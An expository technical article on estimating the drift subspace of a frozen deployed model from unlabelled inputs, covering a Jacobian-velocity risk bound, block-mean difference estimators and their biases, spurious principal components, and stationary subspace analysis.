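# Estimating the drift subspace of a deployed model from unlabelled covariates

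## What a drift subspace is and why anyone estimates it

Engineers usually fit a machine-learning model's parameters to past data, freeze them, and then run the model on new inputs for months or years. Statisticians call these inputs covariates, to distinguish them from the labels the model has to predict. The distribution of the covariates usually changes over that time, and sometimes most of the change is along a few directions in the input space. The span of those directions is the drift subspace. Anyone who logs the inputs can try to estimate it, because the estimate does not require labels.

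An ageing array of gas sensors is a convenient example. A metal-oxide sensor changes its electrical resistance in response to many gases, so a classifier has to use the pattern across the whole array to tell them apart. According to *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026), the sensitivity and selectivity of such sensors drift over their working life, and operators have to recalibrate them periodically. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013) is a public record of this ageing. It contains 13,910 measurements from 16 sensors and six gases, with 128 numbers per measurement. Suppose a classifier is trained on the first few months of such a record and never updated. Two years later, the same dose of acetaldehyde produces a different set of 128 numbers, but the classifier still applies the rule it learned from the early data.

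Retraining would help if labels were available, but after deployment they often are not. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) lists three reasons: labels can be expensive, they can require human work, and the model may predict events that have not happened yet. To get a fresh label for the sensor array, somebody has to expose it to a known gas. Unlabelled readings arrive all day at no extra cost.

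The main theory and experiments on drift subspaces come from Landers (2026), *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, a preprint posted on 7 May 2026 and revised on 27 May. The project page, *Frozen Deployment Under Drift*, still describes an earlier version that lacks the gas-sensor study and a correction term the theory needs. Landers discloses that AI tools assisted with the text, experimental code and algebraic checks. The results may well hold up, but for now they rest on one person's proofs and code.

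### Which distribution is moving

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions of three kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the covariates, $P(X)$, changes while $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each label given the covariates, stays the same. The paper's example is a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the covariates associated with each label do not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Under concept shift, the covariates look the same but their relation to the label changes, for instance because a hospital has revised its treatment protocol.

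An ageing array is not a clean case of covariate shift, although Landers writes of covariate drift. The gas causes the reading, and ageing changes the reading that a given gas causes, so $P(X\mid Y)$ changes even if the proportions of the gases stay the same. Butler and colleagues call this anti-causal features shift and illustrate it with a change of imaging equipment. $P(Y\mid X)$ will generally change too, because a pattern that indicated acetaldehyde in the first year can indicate another gas in the third.

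Identifying the kind of shift matters because different kinds need different remedies. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there and try importance weighting, which reweights the training cases to resemble the new ones, with little success. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, and the right remedy was to calibrate the measurements. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues call this kind of change measurement shift in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021). In their account, the underlying state of the world stays the same while the mapping from that state to the recorded input changes. They treat the variables that alter the mapping as nuisance variables, which contribute nothing to the prediction. Sensor age is one such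 variable.

In a real record such as the gas-sensor archive, the mixture of gases also varies between batches of measurements, and several early batches lack some gases altogether, as *Anchor PCA* (2026) documents. The average reading would therefore have moved even if the sensors had never aged. Unlabelled readings also cannot reveal a pure concept shift, however many are collected, because it leaves $P(X)$ unchanged. The monitoring method *WATCH* (2025) therefore runs a separate test for covariate shift alongside its main alarm. When only the main alarm goes off, the likely cause is a change in $Y$ given $X$.

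### Basis, projection, angle, energy

Each reading from the array is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and ageing moves the point. Landers writes its velocity at time $t$ as

$$\dot X_t = V a(t) + \rho(t).$$

The basis $V$ is a matrix whose $k$ columns are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The vector $a(t)$ gives the speed along each column, and the residual $\rho(t)$ is the rest of the motion. Any motion has such a decomposition for any $V$, but the decomposition becomes useful when $k$ and $\rho$ are both small. The choice of columns is not unique, since rotating them within their span gives another basis for the same subspace.

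An operator cannot observe $\dot X_t$ for a single reading, because the array does not stay in the same gas sample for three years. The operator can instead average the readings over a block, a stretch of consecutive observations such as two weeks, and subtract the average of the previous block. In an invented example with three sensors, the average reading changes by $d = (-0.5, -0.3, 0.1)$ between two blocks, and the estimated drift direction is an equal change in the first two sensors, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The projection of $d$ onto $v$ is the part of $d$ that lies along $v$, here $(-0.4, -0.4, 0)$, which leaves a remainder of $(-0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. The squared length of $d$ is 0.35 and that of the projection is 0.32, so this direction accounts for about 91% of the movement. Captured drift energy is the same fraction with the squared lengths summed over all the block-to-block differences.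 For a general basis $V$, the projection is $VV^\top d$.

Principal angles compare two subspaces, say last year's estimate and this year's. The smallest one is the least angle between any direction in the first subspace and any direction in the second. One then sets that pair aside and repeats the search among the directions at right angles to it, until none remain. An angle of 0° means a shared direction and 90° means a direction in one subspace that is orthogonal to the whole of the other. (The cosines of the angles are the singular values of $V_1^\top V_2$.)

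Principal angles don't depend on how much drift energy lies along each direction, so an estimate can score badly on angles and still capture most of the energy. Suppose 95% of the drift energy lies along one direction and 5% along a second, and a rank-two estimate gets the first exactly right and the second entirely wrong. The largest principal angle is then 90°, the worst possible value, but the estimate still captures at least 95% of the energy.

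### Why direction matters

Whether input drift harms a model depends on the direction of the drift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* criticises shift detectors for raising false alarms when the distribution has moved but the model still works. For example, a toy classifier might compute its score, the raw output before conversion to a probability, as $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two sensors. A one-unit drift in $x_1$ moves the score by 3, while the same drift in $x_2$ moves it by 0.1, so the squared effects on the score differ by a factor of 900.

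Landers turns this into an inequality. Let $r(t)$ be the risk, the model's expected loss at time $t$, over a deployment from time 0 to $T$, and let $U$ be a time drawn uniformly at random from that period. The variance of $r(U)$, which Landers calls volatility, measures how much performance fluctuates.

The argument starts from the fact that a quantity cannot wander far if it never changes quickly. In exact form this is the Poincaré inequality,

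$$\mathrm{Var}\,(r(U)) \le \frac{T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T r'(t)^2\,dt,$$

with equality when $r$ traces half a cosine wave. To bound the volatility it is then enough to bound the derivative of the risk. Let $g(x)$ be the expected loss at input $x$, averaged over the labels that can occur there, so that $r(t) = \mathbb{E}\,g(X_t)$. The chain rule gives $r'(t) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X_t)^\top \dot X_t]$.

The next step relies on an assumption. Landers supposes that moving the input changes the expected loss only by changing the model's score, or at least that this channel dominates: $|\nabla g(X_t)^\top \dot X_t| \le \beta\,\|J_f(X_t)\dot X_t\|$. Here $J_f$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs, and $\beta$ is a cap on how fast the loss responds to the score. The product $J_f(X_t)\dot X_t$ is the rate at which the drift is currently moving the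 score. Let $\kappa(t)$ be the mean square of that rate, $\mathbb{E}\|J_f(X_t)\dot X_t\|^2$. Squaring the assumed inequality and substituting it into the Poincaré inequality gives the Jacobian-velocity bound:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,(r(U)) \le T\Big(\frac{\beta}{\pi}\Big)^2\int_0^T \kappa(t)\,dt.$$

Two further technical conditions must hold. The input paths must be continuous enough to have a velocity of finite energy, and the chain rule must hold along them. ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, meet the chain rule condition as long as the inputs almost never fall exactly on a kink.

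Landers's undated web note, *Dynamics Shift and Geometric Robustness in Classification*, also gives a version that ignores the direction of drift. It replaces the Jacobian term with $L^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\dot X_t\|^2$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the expected loss in any direction. In the toy classifier, this version would give harmless drift in the second sensor the same weight as drift in the first.

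Substituting $\dot X_t = Va(t) + \rho(t)$ gives the low-rank corollary. Since the squared length of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths,

$$\mathrm{Var}\,(r(U)) \le \frac{2\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\Big[\|J_f(X_t)V\|_F^2\,\|a(t)\|^2 + \|J_f(X_t)\rho(t)\|^2\Big]dt.$$

The quantity $\|J_f V\|_F^2$ is the model's squared sensitivity summed over the $k$ drift directions. An engineer can do little about $a(t)$, which depends on how fast the sensors age, but training can make the model less sensitive along $V$ without changing its sensitivity in other directions. The second term contains the drift that the basis misses.

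Low Jacobian-velocity energy guarantees a steady risk (under the assumption), but high energy does not guarantee a volatile one, since a risk that oscillates rapidly within a narrow band has a large derivative and a small variance. The web note's claim that high accumulated energy forces high volatility is therefore wrong. Landers trained small classifiers on a synthetic stream with one drifting coordinate. For ordinary training over 20 random seeds, the mean volatility was 0.00325, against 0.00515 on the right-hand side of the Poincaré inequality. The full Jacobian-velocity bound also held but was looser.

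Volatility is also an odd thing to minimise, because it rises even when the risk falls, and a model that performs equally badly throughout deployment has zero volatility. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses an excessive rise of the risk above its level under normal conditions as its criterion, which is probably more natural for an operator.

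### When the score is not the whole story

The assumption about the score can fail even under pure covariate shift. If the inputs drift into a region where the labels have different odds, the expected loss changes there although the model's output may not have moved at all. For a binary label with probability $\eta(x)$ and the usual cross-entropy loss, one can write the derivative out in full:

$$g'(x) = \big(\sigma(f(x)) - \eta(x)\big)f'(x) - \eta'(x)f(x),$$

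where $f$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function that turns it into a probability. Flattening the model shrinks $f'$ and with it the first term. The second does not contain $f'$. Landers's revised theory carries this conditional-risk remainder along as an extra quantity $q_t$, so that $\beta\|J_f(X_t)\dot X_t\| + q_t$ takes the place of the Jacobian term alone.

A stress test shows how much this can matter. Landers moved a single input steadily from 0 to 2 and kept the probability of a positive label at $\sigma(1 + cx)$ at all times. The slope $c$ took five values from 0 to 2, with 100 seeds for each. At $c = 0$, the label probability is about 0.73 everywhere, and the drift-aligned penalty, a training term that flattens the model along the drift direction, cut the volatility from 0.0092 to 0.00000006. At $c = 2$, the label probability climbs from 0.73 to above 0.99 along the path.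 The penalised model was still almost flat, with a directional energy of 0.0012, but its volatility was 0.0055. In all 400 penalised runs with $c$ above zero, the bound held only when it included the remainder.

When the only change is sensor ageing, the remainder vanishes, whereas under pure covariate shift it may not. The gas stays the same and only the reading changes, so each input keeps its label and the loss can change only through the score. Landers's synthetic stream works this way, and the preprint describes it as "label-preserving transport rather than pure covariate shift". The web note omits the remainder because it assumes a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$ but differentiates the loss as if each input kept its label. In the real gas-sensor record, the mixture and the concentrations also change, so some of the change in risk may not pass through the score. Landers recommends a richer model,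 labels or adaptation where the remainder is large. The theory does not cover simultaneous concept shift.

### What the estimate is for

An estimate of $V$ has two uses. During training, it defines the drift-aligned penalty, which Landers abbreviates to DTR. The engineer minimises the ordinary training loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\|J_f V\|_F^2$ over the training inputs, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. This penalises the model's sensitivity only along the drift directions, whereas an isotropic penalty would reduce it in every direction, including those that carry the signal. During deployment, the estimate supports a monitor called the hazard score, which multiplies the squared speed of the drift by the model's squared sensitivity along the current drift direction, so it needs no labels either.

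The theorem assumes that $V$ is known. In practice, someone has to estimate it from noisy averages, and an error in the estimate moves part of the drift from the first term of the corollary to the second, which the penalty does not target.

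## Estimating the directions from movements of the mean

The average input is the easiest quantity to track in an unlabelled log. Its movement from block to block gives an estimate of the drift direction, using only averages, subtraction and a singular value decomposition. But block means also move by chance. With many features, this chance movement can be larger than the real movement, and if the features are correlated, it also tends to lie along a particular direction, whatever the direction of the drift. Adding more blocks does not remove this tendency.

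### From a log to a basis

The engineer starts by choosing which vectors to average. For a sensor array, the raw inputs are the natural choice because each coordinate is a physical quantity with a meaningful mean. The pixel-by-pixel mean of two weeks of photographs is a grey blur, so for images or text, averaging embeddings, the vectors of activations from one of a model's hidden layers, makes more sense. A basis in embedding space has to be used with the Jacobian of the layers above the embedding, and if the engineer retrains the lower layers, the embedding changes and the old basis becomes meaningless. Embeddings also mix different kinds of drift, because a change in spread can shift the mean of the embedding. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so if its input is normal with mean zero, doubling the input's standard deviation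 doubles the mean of the output.

The next choice is how to scale the features, because singular vectors depend on units. If one channel is in millivolts rather than volts, its movement is 1,000 times larger and it will probably become the drift direction. The usual solution is to standardise each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training data, not the deployment record. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) point out in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* that a non-stationary variable has no fixed population mean, and that its sample standard deviation grows without limit as the record gets longer.

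This is a problem for drift estimation because standardisation shrinks the drift most in the features that drift most. Suppose a feature has an ordinary spread of 1 and its mean rises steadily by $D$ over the deployment. Its standard deviation over the whole record is $\sqrt{1 + D^2/12}$, so a rise of 10 shrinks to about 3.3 after standardisation, and no standardised rise can exceed 3.46.

Standardizing with training statistics usually puts the basis and the Jacobian in the same coordinates, because the frozen model usually receives its inputs on the training scale. These statistics can mislead when the training period is short. One of Landers's experiments uses the UCI Air Quality record, which has hourly readings from five gas sensors in an Italian city together with temperature and humidity, and trains on the first 12 weeks. That is about one season, so the standard deviation can understate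 how much the temperature varies over a year, and an ordinary change of season may then look like a very large drift. The problem is worse for features that were nearly constant in training, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes a trivial change enormous. Setting a minimum standard deviation is sensible.

The engineer cuts the record into blocks of $n$ readings, computes the mean $\hat\mu_b$ of each block $b$, and takes the differences $d_b = \hat\mu_b - \hat\mu_{b-1}$. The $m$ differences become the rows of a matrix $D$, with one column per feature. The singular value decomposition $D = USV^\top$ gives orthonormal directions in input space, ordered by how much of the squared length of the differences lies along each. The first $k$ directions form the basis. They are also the top $k$ eigenvectors of $D^\top D$, which is more convenient for studying the errors.

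### Three versions of the estimator

The simplest version takes the difference $d$ between the means of two blocks and divides it by its length, giving $v = d/\|d\|$. Landers's hazard score uses this estimate, with the change in the mean since the previous block as the current drift direction. The estimate responds immediately when the drift changes direction, but it can give only one direction and contains all the sampling error of the two means.

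With a longer record, we can estimate the directions from the singular vectors of many block-mean differences. Because the decomposition works with squares, the sign of a movement does not matter. A seasonal change therefore counts towards the same direction both when it develops and when it reverses, whereas a plain average of the differences would cancel it. Large movements also count for more than small ones. Normalising every difference to unit length would remove that weighting, but then a fortnight in which the difference is only noise would count as much as a fortnight of rapid ageing.

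The amount of averaging depends on the number of differences. For the gas sensors, Landers had five batches of measurements from before deployment, and so four differences in a space of 128 features. Validation selected all four singular vectors, so the basis spans exactly the four differences and keeps all their noise. For Air Quality, Landers divided the deployment period into 20 two-week blocks and kept two directions, so more of the noise can average out.

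The remaining version takes differences between individual readings, $X_t - X_{t-\Delta}$, rather than between block means, and finds their principal directions. *Drift–Tangent Regularization*, an undated note by Landers on an early form of the method, recommends this version for capturing features that move together. The preprint lists it too, but the gas-sensor and Air Quality experiments use block means, which the error formulas show was the better choice.

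### How far off is a single difference?

The basic formula below is textbook statistics, and the examples that follow apply it to invented numbers; neither the formula nor the examples come from Landers.

Let $\delta$ be the true shift of the mean between two blocks, and let $\Sigma$ be the within-block covariance, the ordinary spread of readings inside a block. If the readings are independent, each block mean equals the true mean plus an error with covariance $\Sigma/n$. The observed difference is therefore $d = \delta + e_2 - e_1$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two errors. Multiplying $d$ by its own transpose and taking the expectation eliminates the cross terms, because the errors have mean zero and are independent of each other. What remains is

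$$\mathbb{E}[dd^\top] = \delta\delta^\top + \frac{2\Sigma}{n}.$$

The first term has rank one and points along the true shift. The second is noise, and it has the shape of the data's own covariance. (For blocks of unequal sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the factor $2/n$ becomes $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$.)

Suppose there are 128 standardised features, all independent, so that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The mean shifts by a vector of length 0.5, half of one feature's standard deviation. With 80 readings per block, the noise in any single direction has a variance of only $2/80 = 0.025$. But 127 directions are orthogonal to the shift, and their squared errors add up to about 3.2, against 0.25 for the shift itself. In general the angle $\theta$ between the observed difference and the true shift is roughly

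$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac{2(p-1)}{n\,\|\delta\|^2},$$

where $p$ is the number of features. For this example it gives:

| Readings per block | Typical angle to the true direction | Share of the true shift's energy captured |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 74° | 7% |
| 800 | 48° | 44% |
| 8,000 | 20° | 89% |

A direction chosen at random in 128 dimensions is typically about 85° from the true one, so an estimate from 80 readings per block is only slightly better than a guess. Reducing the error to 10° would take almost 33,000 readings per block.

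Several shifts in the same direction make that direction much easier to estimate. If the mean moves by 0.5 in each of 20 consecutive steps, the last block differs from the first by 10. The noise in that difference is no larger than for a single step, so with 800 readings per block the angle falls from 48° to about 3°.

### Correlated features bias the direction

When features are independent, the noise is equal in every direction, so it obscures the drift without biasing the estimate towards any particular wrong direction. Real features are seldom independent. In the gas-sensor record, each sensor supplies eight of the features, and many features across the array tend to change together when a dose of gas arrives, so most of the ordinary variation lies along a few directions.

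Suppose the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 40, which means that one direction holds 40 of the 128 units of variance. The drift is at right angles to it, along a direction in which the readings have a variance of only 0.5. Between blocks of 500 readings the mean shifts by 0.2. Along the drift direction, the expected squared difference is

$$0.2^2 + \frac{2 \times 0.5}{500} = 0.042,$$

while along the direction of greatest variance, where nothing has drifted, it is

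$$\frac{2 \times 40}{500} = 0.16.$$

The estimator therefore returns the data's first principal component, the direction in which the readings ordinarily vary most. Adding more blocks of 500 readings does not help, because the estimate converges to the top eigenvector of the expected matrix, which is the wrong direction. Longer blocks help, but in this example each needs about 2,000 readings before the drift direction becomes the top eigenvector.

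This mistake is hard to notice because the wrong direction looks plausible. It shows many sensors moving together, and it is stable from one estimate to the next, as one would hope of a real drift direction. A drift-aligned penalty built on it would flatten the model along the sensors' common response to gas, which the classifier may need to tell the gases apart.

Since the bias has a known form, the engineer can subtract it:

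$$\hat M = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b d_b d_b^\top - \frac{2}{n}\hat\Sigma.$$

$\hat\Sigma$ should come from the deviations of readings from their own block mean, so that movement between blocks does not affect it. The top eigenvectors of $\hat M$ replace the singular vectors of $D$. Some eigenvalues of $\hat M$ will be negative by chance, and the corresponding directions show no evidence of drift.

Subtraction makes the matrix right on average, but the estimate from a single record can still be far off. In the example, the noise along the direction of greatest variance averages 0.16 per difference. With 20 blocks, the average over the 19 differences still varies from one record to another with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is larger than the signal of 0.04, so the corrected matrix could easily give the wrong direction. Reducing this standard deviation to 0.02 would take roughly 200 differences.

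Whitening deals with this better. The engineer multiplies each difference by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that the ordinary spread is the same in every direction. The noise term becomes $2I/n$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the noise is also equal in every direction. In the example, the squared shift becomes $0.04/0.5 = 0.08$ against a noise of 0.004, and the drift direction clearly comes first. After finding the top singular vectors in the whitened space, the engineer multiplies them by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to return to the original coordinates and then makes them orthonormal again.

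An easy mistake in the return step is to multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ a second time instead of by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. This gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, Fisher's discriminant, which is the direction that best separates the readings of one block from those of the next. It is useful for detecting a shift, but the inputs do not move along it, and the penalty must use the direction in which they move.

Whitening also has drawbacks. It ranks directions by the size of the shift relative to the ordinary spread, so a tiny shift in a low-variance direction can rank above a large shift in a high-variance one. It also requires a usable inverse of $\Sigma$, and with 128 correlated features some eigenvalues will be close to zero and badly estimated. Adding a small constant to all the eigenvalues is a common precaution. Finally, whitening can't improve an estimate based on a single difference, because when $D$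 has only one row, whitening it and transforming back returns the original vector.

### Differences between individual readings

The same derivation applies to $X_t - X_{t-\Delta}$, except that each "block" now contains one reading. For independent readings,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X_t - X_{t-\Delta})(X_t - X_{t-\Delta})^\top\big] = \delta\delta^\top + 2\Sigma.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $n$. A longer window supplies more pairs, which give a more accurate estimate of the right-hand side, but the full $2\Sigma$ is always part of it. In the correlated example, the direction of greatest variance contributes 80 and the drift direction 1.04. More data will not reverse that order, so without subtraction or whitening the method returns the first principal component of ordinary variation at any window length.

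When a reading is positively correlated with the one $\Delta$ steps earlier, part of the noise cancels in their difference. For features that share an autocorrelation of $\rho$ at that lag, the noise covariance shrinks to $2(1-\rho)\Sigma$. Differences between individual readings therefore make more sense when the pairs are natural, such as two measurements of the same reference gas or of the same machine a year apart. In an ordinary stream, a lag short enough to give a high correlation is usually too short for much drift to accumulate.

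The decomposition also has to run on uncentred differences. Most software for principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the mean of its input, and the mean of the differences is the drift. If every pair has the same shift $\delta$, centring removes the drift completely and leaves exactly $2\Sigma$. Centring block-mean differences likewise removes their average, which is the total displacement of the mean divided by the number of steps. The analysis would then show only how the drift speeds up, slows down or turns, which is close to nothing for a steadily ageing sensor.

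### Block length and lag

A longer block reduces the noise. Under a steady drift it also increases the shift, because the centres of neighbouring blocks are further apart. If the 128-feature stream supplies 400 readings a week and its mean moves by 0.25 a week, the angle is about 73° with one-week blocks, 48° with two-week blocks and 22° with four-week blocks. Doubling the block length multiplies the ratio of squared shift to noise variance by eight.

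Movements that reverse limit this method. A block of whole days averages out the daily cycle, which is usually desirable. Blocks of 36 hours would alternate between two nights with one day and two days with one night, so the differences between their means would show a large oscillation caused only by the time of day. Gaps in the record can have a similar effect. In the Air Quality data, Landers removes rows with missing values, and the 20 deployment blocks contain about 260 readings each on average, although two weeks have 336 hours. If the missing hours fall mostly at night in one block and during the day in the next, the means will differ even without drift.

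Averaging also protects against outliers, which matter here because the decomposition squares every value. Hamilton and colleagues give an example in which errors usually have a standard deviation of 1, but one in ten comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5. A single error exceeds four of its overall standard deviations 1.4% of the time. The sum or average of 24 such errors exceeds four of its own standard deviations 0.005% of the time.

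All of this assumes independent readings, but sensor readings taken a few minutes apart are correlated. If the correlation between a feature's readings $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, the variance of a long block's mean is larger by a factor of $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 19, so the mean of $n$ readings is only as precise as the mean of $n/19$ independent ones. If all 128 features behaved like this, a block of 8,000 readings would be equivalent to 421 independent ones, and the angle would be about 57° instead of 20°. If the hourly Air Quality readings also had $\rho = 0.9$, a block of 260 would be equivalent to about 14.

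Faster sampling does not solve this problem. Landers's third dataset records weather and electricity consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan every ten minutes, so each monthly deployment block has 4,392 rows. But if a weather channel had a correlation of 0.99 from one row to the next, those rows would be worth only about 22 independent ones.

Autocorrelation also affects the correction for correlated features. Slow features such as temperature have noisier block means than fast ones with the same variance, so subtracting $2\hat\Sigma/n$ removes too little noise along slow directions, and whitening with $\hat\Sigma$ leaves those directions too prominent. Both steps should use the long-run covariance, which is $\Sigma$ plus the covariances between readings at different times. A simple way to estimate it is to split each block into shorter stretches, perhaps whole days, and measure how much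 their means vary around the block mean. The stretches need to be long enough that neighbouring ones are nearly independent.

The lag between the blocks is a separate choice. Landers compares each block with the one immediately before it, which suits abrupt changes but gives slow ones too little weight. In a record of 21 blocks, suppose the mean drifts steadily along one direction by a total of 3, and a single block in the middle is off by 0.5 along another direction, perhaps because of a holiday. Consecutive differences split the drift into 20 steps of 0.15, with a total energy of $20 \times 0.15^2 = 0.45$. The odd block affects two differences, with a total energy of $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$, so its direction ranks above the drift. With a lag of five blocks, there are 16 differences of 0.75 along the drift, with a total energy of 9, and the odd block still contributes 0.5.

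Seasonal movement depends on the lag differently. For an annual cycle of amplitude $A$, values $L$ months apart differ by at most $2A\sin(\pi L/12)$, which is about $A/2$ at one month, $2A$ at six months and zero at twelve. A twelve-month lag is therefore useful for studying ageing without the seasons if the record lasts several years, but the Tetouan data cover only one year.

A drawback of a long lag is that overlapping differences resemble one another. Hamilton and colleagues encountered this problem in economics, where they forecast each variable $h$ periods ahead from its own past and run PCA on the forecast errors. A longer horizon makes the errors more serially correlated, which in small samples makes PCA more likely to find factors (influences shared by several variables) that do not exist. In their simulations a two-year horizon worked well with 50 years of data, but for shorter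 samples they recommend a horizon of one year or one month. Their method would be a poor substitute for block differences, though, because forecasting a variable from its own past removes the steady trends that a drift estimate is meant to capture. The section on updating covers how much of the past to include in an estimate that moves along with the deployment.

### Why principal components of the levels mislead

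One can also skip the differences and run PCA on the block means themselves, or on the whole log of readings. The first component is then the direction along which the inputs spread out most over time. This works if the mean moves steadily in one direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, note that for a random walk with constant drift, the first component gives the drift direction once the walk is long enough.

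The same analysis, however, produces a dominant component even when there is no common direction. Suppose the means of 128 features follow independent random walks. The steps have no preferred direction, and no small subspace contains most of their variance. Yet the first principal component of the levels accounts for about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Onatski and Wang (2021) proved in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few components account for nearly all the variation in high-dimensional data of this kind. The standard eigenvalue plot and the usual criteria for counting factors then suggest a few common factors in data that have none.

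The figure of 61% comes from the shape of a random walk over time. A walk does not hop around its average. It wanders off and stays away for long periods, so after centring, much of its path looks like some multiple of a slow wave that is high at one end of the record and low at the other. When there are many independent walks, the wave shapes that fit them best are cosines, and the $k$-th one accounts for variance in proportion to $1/(\pi k)^2$. Those terms add up to $1/6$, and so the first component's share is

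$$\frac{1/\pi^2}{1/6} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

The direction of the first component in feature space is the list of multiples, one for each feature. It shows which features happened to end up higher than they started and which lower. The mean did move that way, but the direction does not help predict later movement, because the next steps of the walks are independent of the earlier ones. If the steps are equally large in all features, any fixed direction will capture on average $1/128$ of their energy, or 0.8%. An engineer who relied on the 61% would penalise the model along a direction that has no special role in the coming year.

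*Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) extends the result from exact random walks to variables that return to their average, but slowly compared with the length of the record. It also describes how the economist Harald Uhlig came across the effect while discussing a study of 245 quarterly economic series. He generated artificial series that were just as persistent but independent of one another, and compared how much variance the first few components explained in each case. The results were so similar that he at first suspected a coding error. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) report serious spurious relationships even when the persistence is mild and affects only a small part of a large dataset. Sensor baselines and outdoor temperatures are persistent in this way.

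Standardising the series does not remove the effect, as Onatski and Wang show in the *Supplement to "Spurious Factor Analysis"* (2021). They also work out what happens when each series is mostly white noise with a weak random walk underneath, which is a reasonable description of a raw sensor log. The first component is unrelated to the cosine wave until the walk reaches a certain strength, after which the two begin to align. This threshold is low. For 128 features and 1,000 readings, the formula gives a walk that wanders by only about a sixth of the noise's standard deviation over the whole record, though this number is approximate because the result is a limit for large datasets. The spurious component is still small at that strength, and it grows with the walk.

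Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always compare the analysis in levels with the analysis in differences. For independent random walks, the differences are the independent steps, and with a long enough record no direction stands out. In *Beware of Spurious Factors*, a blog post on the 2021 paper, Raviv passes on a less formal check, which is to plot the component over time and see whether it resembles the spurious ones.

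Neither check is conclusive for drift. A steady drift plots as a straight line, which has a correlation of 0.993 with the first half-wave of a cosine, so the two are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye in noisy data. Comparing levels with differences is more informative, but as the 21-block example showed, a real slow drift can dominate the levels while one odd week dominates the consecutive differences. When the two analyses disagree, it helps to repeat the differences at longer lags, and to estimate the direction from the first half of the record and measure how much of the movement in the second half it captures. That share stays high for a steady drift but falls to about one part in 128 for independent random walks.

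## Estimating the directions when the spread or shape of the data changes

Suppose one sensor in an array develops a loose connection. Its readings still average zero, but their variance doubles from 1 to 2. The true mean never moves, so any difference between block means is sampling noise, while the variances reveal the fault easily. With 500 independent normal readings per block, the estimated variance rises by 1 with a standard error of about 0.14. (These numbers are invented, like those in every example below that names no source.)

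The fault still affects the frozen model's output. If the model raises an alarm whenever this reading exceeds 2, the share of readings that trigger it rises from 2.3% to 7.9%. The fault also affects the Jacobian-velocity bound in Landers's theory, which includes the squared velocity. If the readings spread out gradually, those above the mean move up and those below it move down, so the average velocity is zero but the average squared velocity is not. The sensor's direction therefore belongs in the drift subspace, although no estimator based on block means can find it.

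The simplest method is to subtract the covariance matrix of one block from that of another. If the only change is extra, independent variation along a direction $a$, the difference is $aa^\top$, and its top eigenvector points along $a$. The estimate is noisy because 128 features have 8,256 distinct covariance entries, compared with only 128 means. If the features are independent with unit variance and each block has 8,000 readings, a doubling of the variance along one direction gives an estimate about 12° off. A 10% rise would be too small to detect, because it adds only 0.1 to the difference along that direction, while noise alone produces eigenvalues of up to about 0.36.

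### Stationary subspace analysis

Stationary subspace analysis (SSA) uses the means and covariances of many blocks together. *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis*, by Blythe, von Bünau and colleagues (2011), sets out the model behind it:

$$x(t) = A_s\,s(t) + A_n\,n(t).$$

The readings $x(t) = A_s s(t) + A_n n(t)$ are a fixed linear mixture of hidden sources, and the mixing matrix $[A_s\ A_n]$ is invertible but unknown. The stationary sources $s(t)$ keep the same mean and covariance throughout, while the mean or covariance of the $k$ non-stationary sources $n(t)$ changes. When a non-stationary source changes, the readings move along the columns of $A_n$, so those columns span the drift subspace.

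The data determine different things about stationary and non-stationary sources. Suppose a stationary gas signal $s$ reaches two sensors equally and a non-stationary fault $n$ affects only the first, so that $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = s$. An analyst can recover $s$, up to scale, by finding a stationary combination of the readings. The fault signal cannot be recovered, because $x_1$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$ are all non-stationary and nothing in the model singles out the right one. The analyst can still recover the direction in which the fault moves the readings, $(1, 0)$, because it is the only direction at right angles to the weights $(0, 1)$ of the stationary combination. The direction belonging to $s$ is ambiguous, because one could equally define the non-stationary source as $n + s$, and then $s$ would affect only the second sensor.

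This is convenient for a drift-aligned penalty, which needs the direction of movement but not the fault signal. A monitor, however, needs a combination of readings that shows the change clearly. In the example, if $s$ and $n$ both start with variance 1 and the variance of $n$ doubles, the variance of $x_1$ rises by half while that of $x_1 - x_2$ doubles. Blythe and colleagues therefore add a variant that searches for the most non-stationary combination. It differs from ordinary SSA when the covariance between stationary and non-stationary sources changes, as they found in vibration data from a pump with worn gears.

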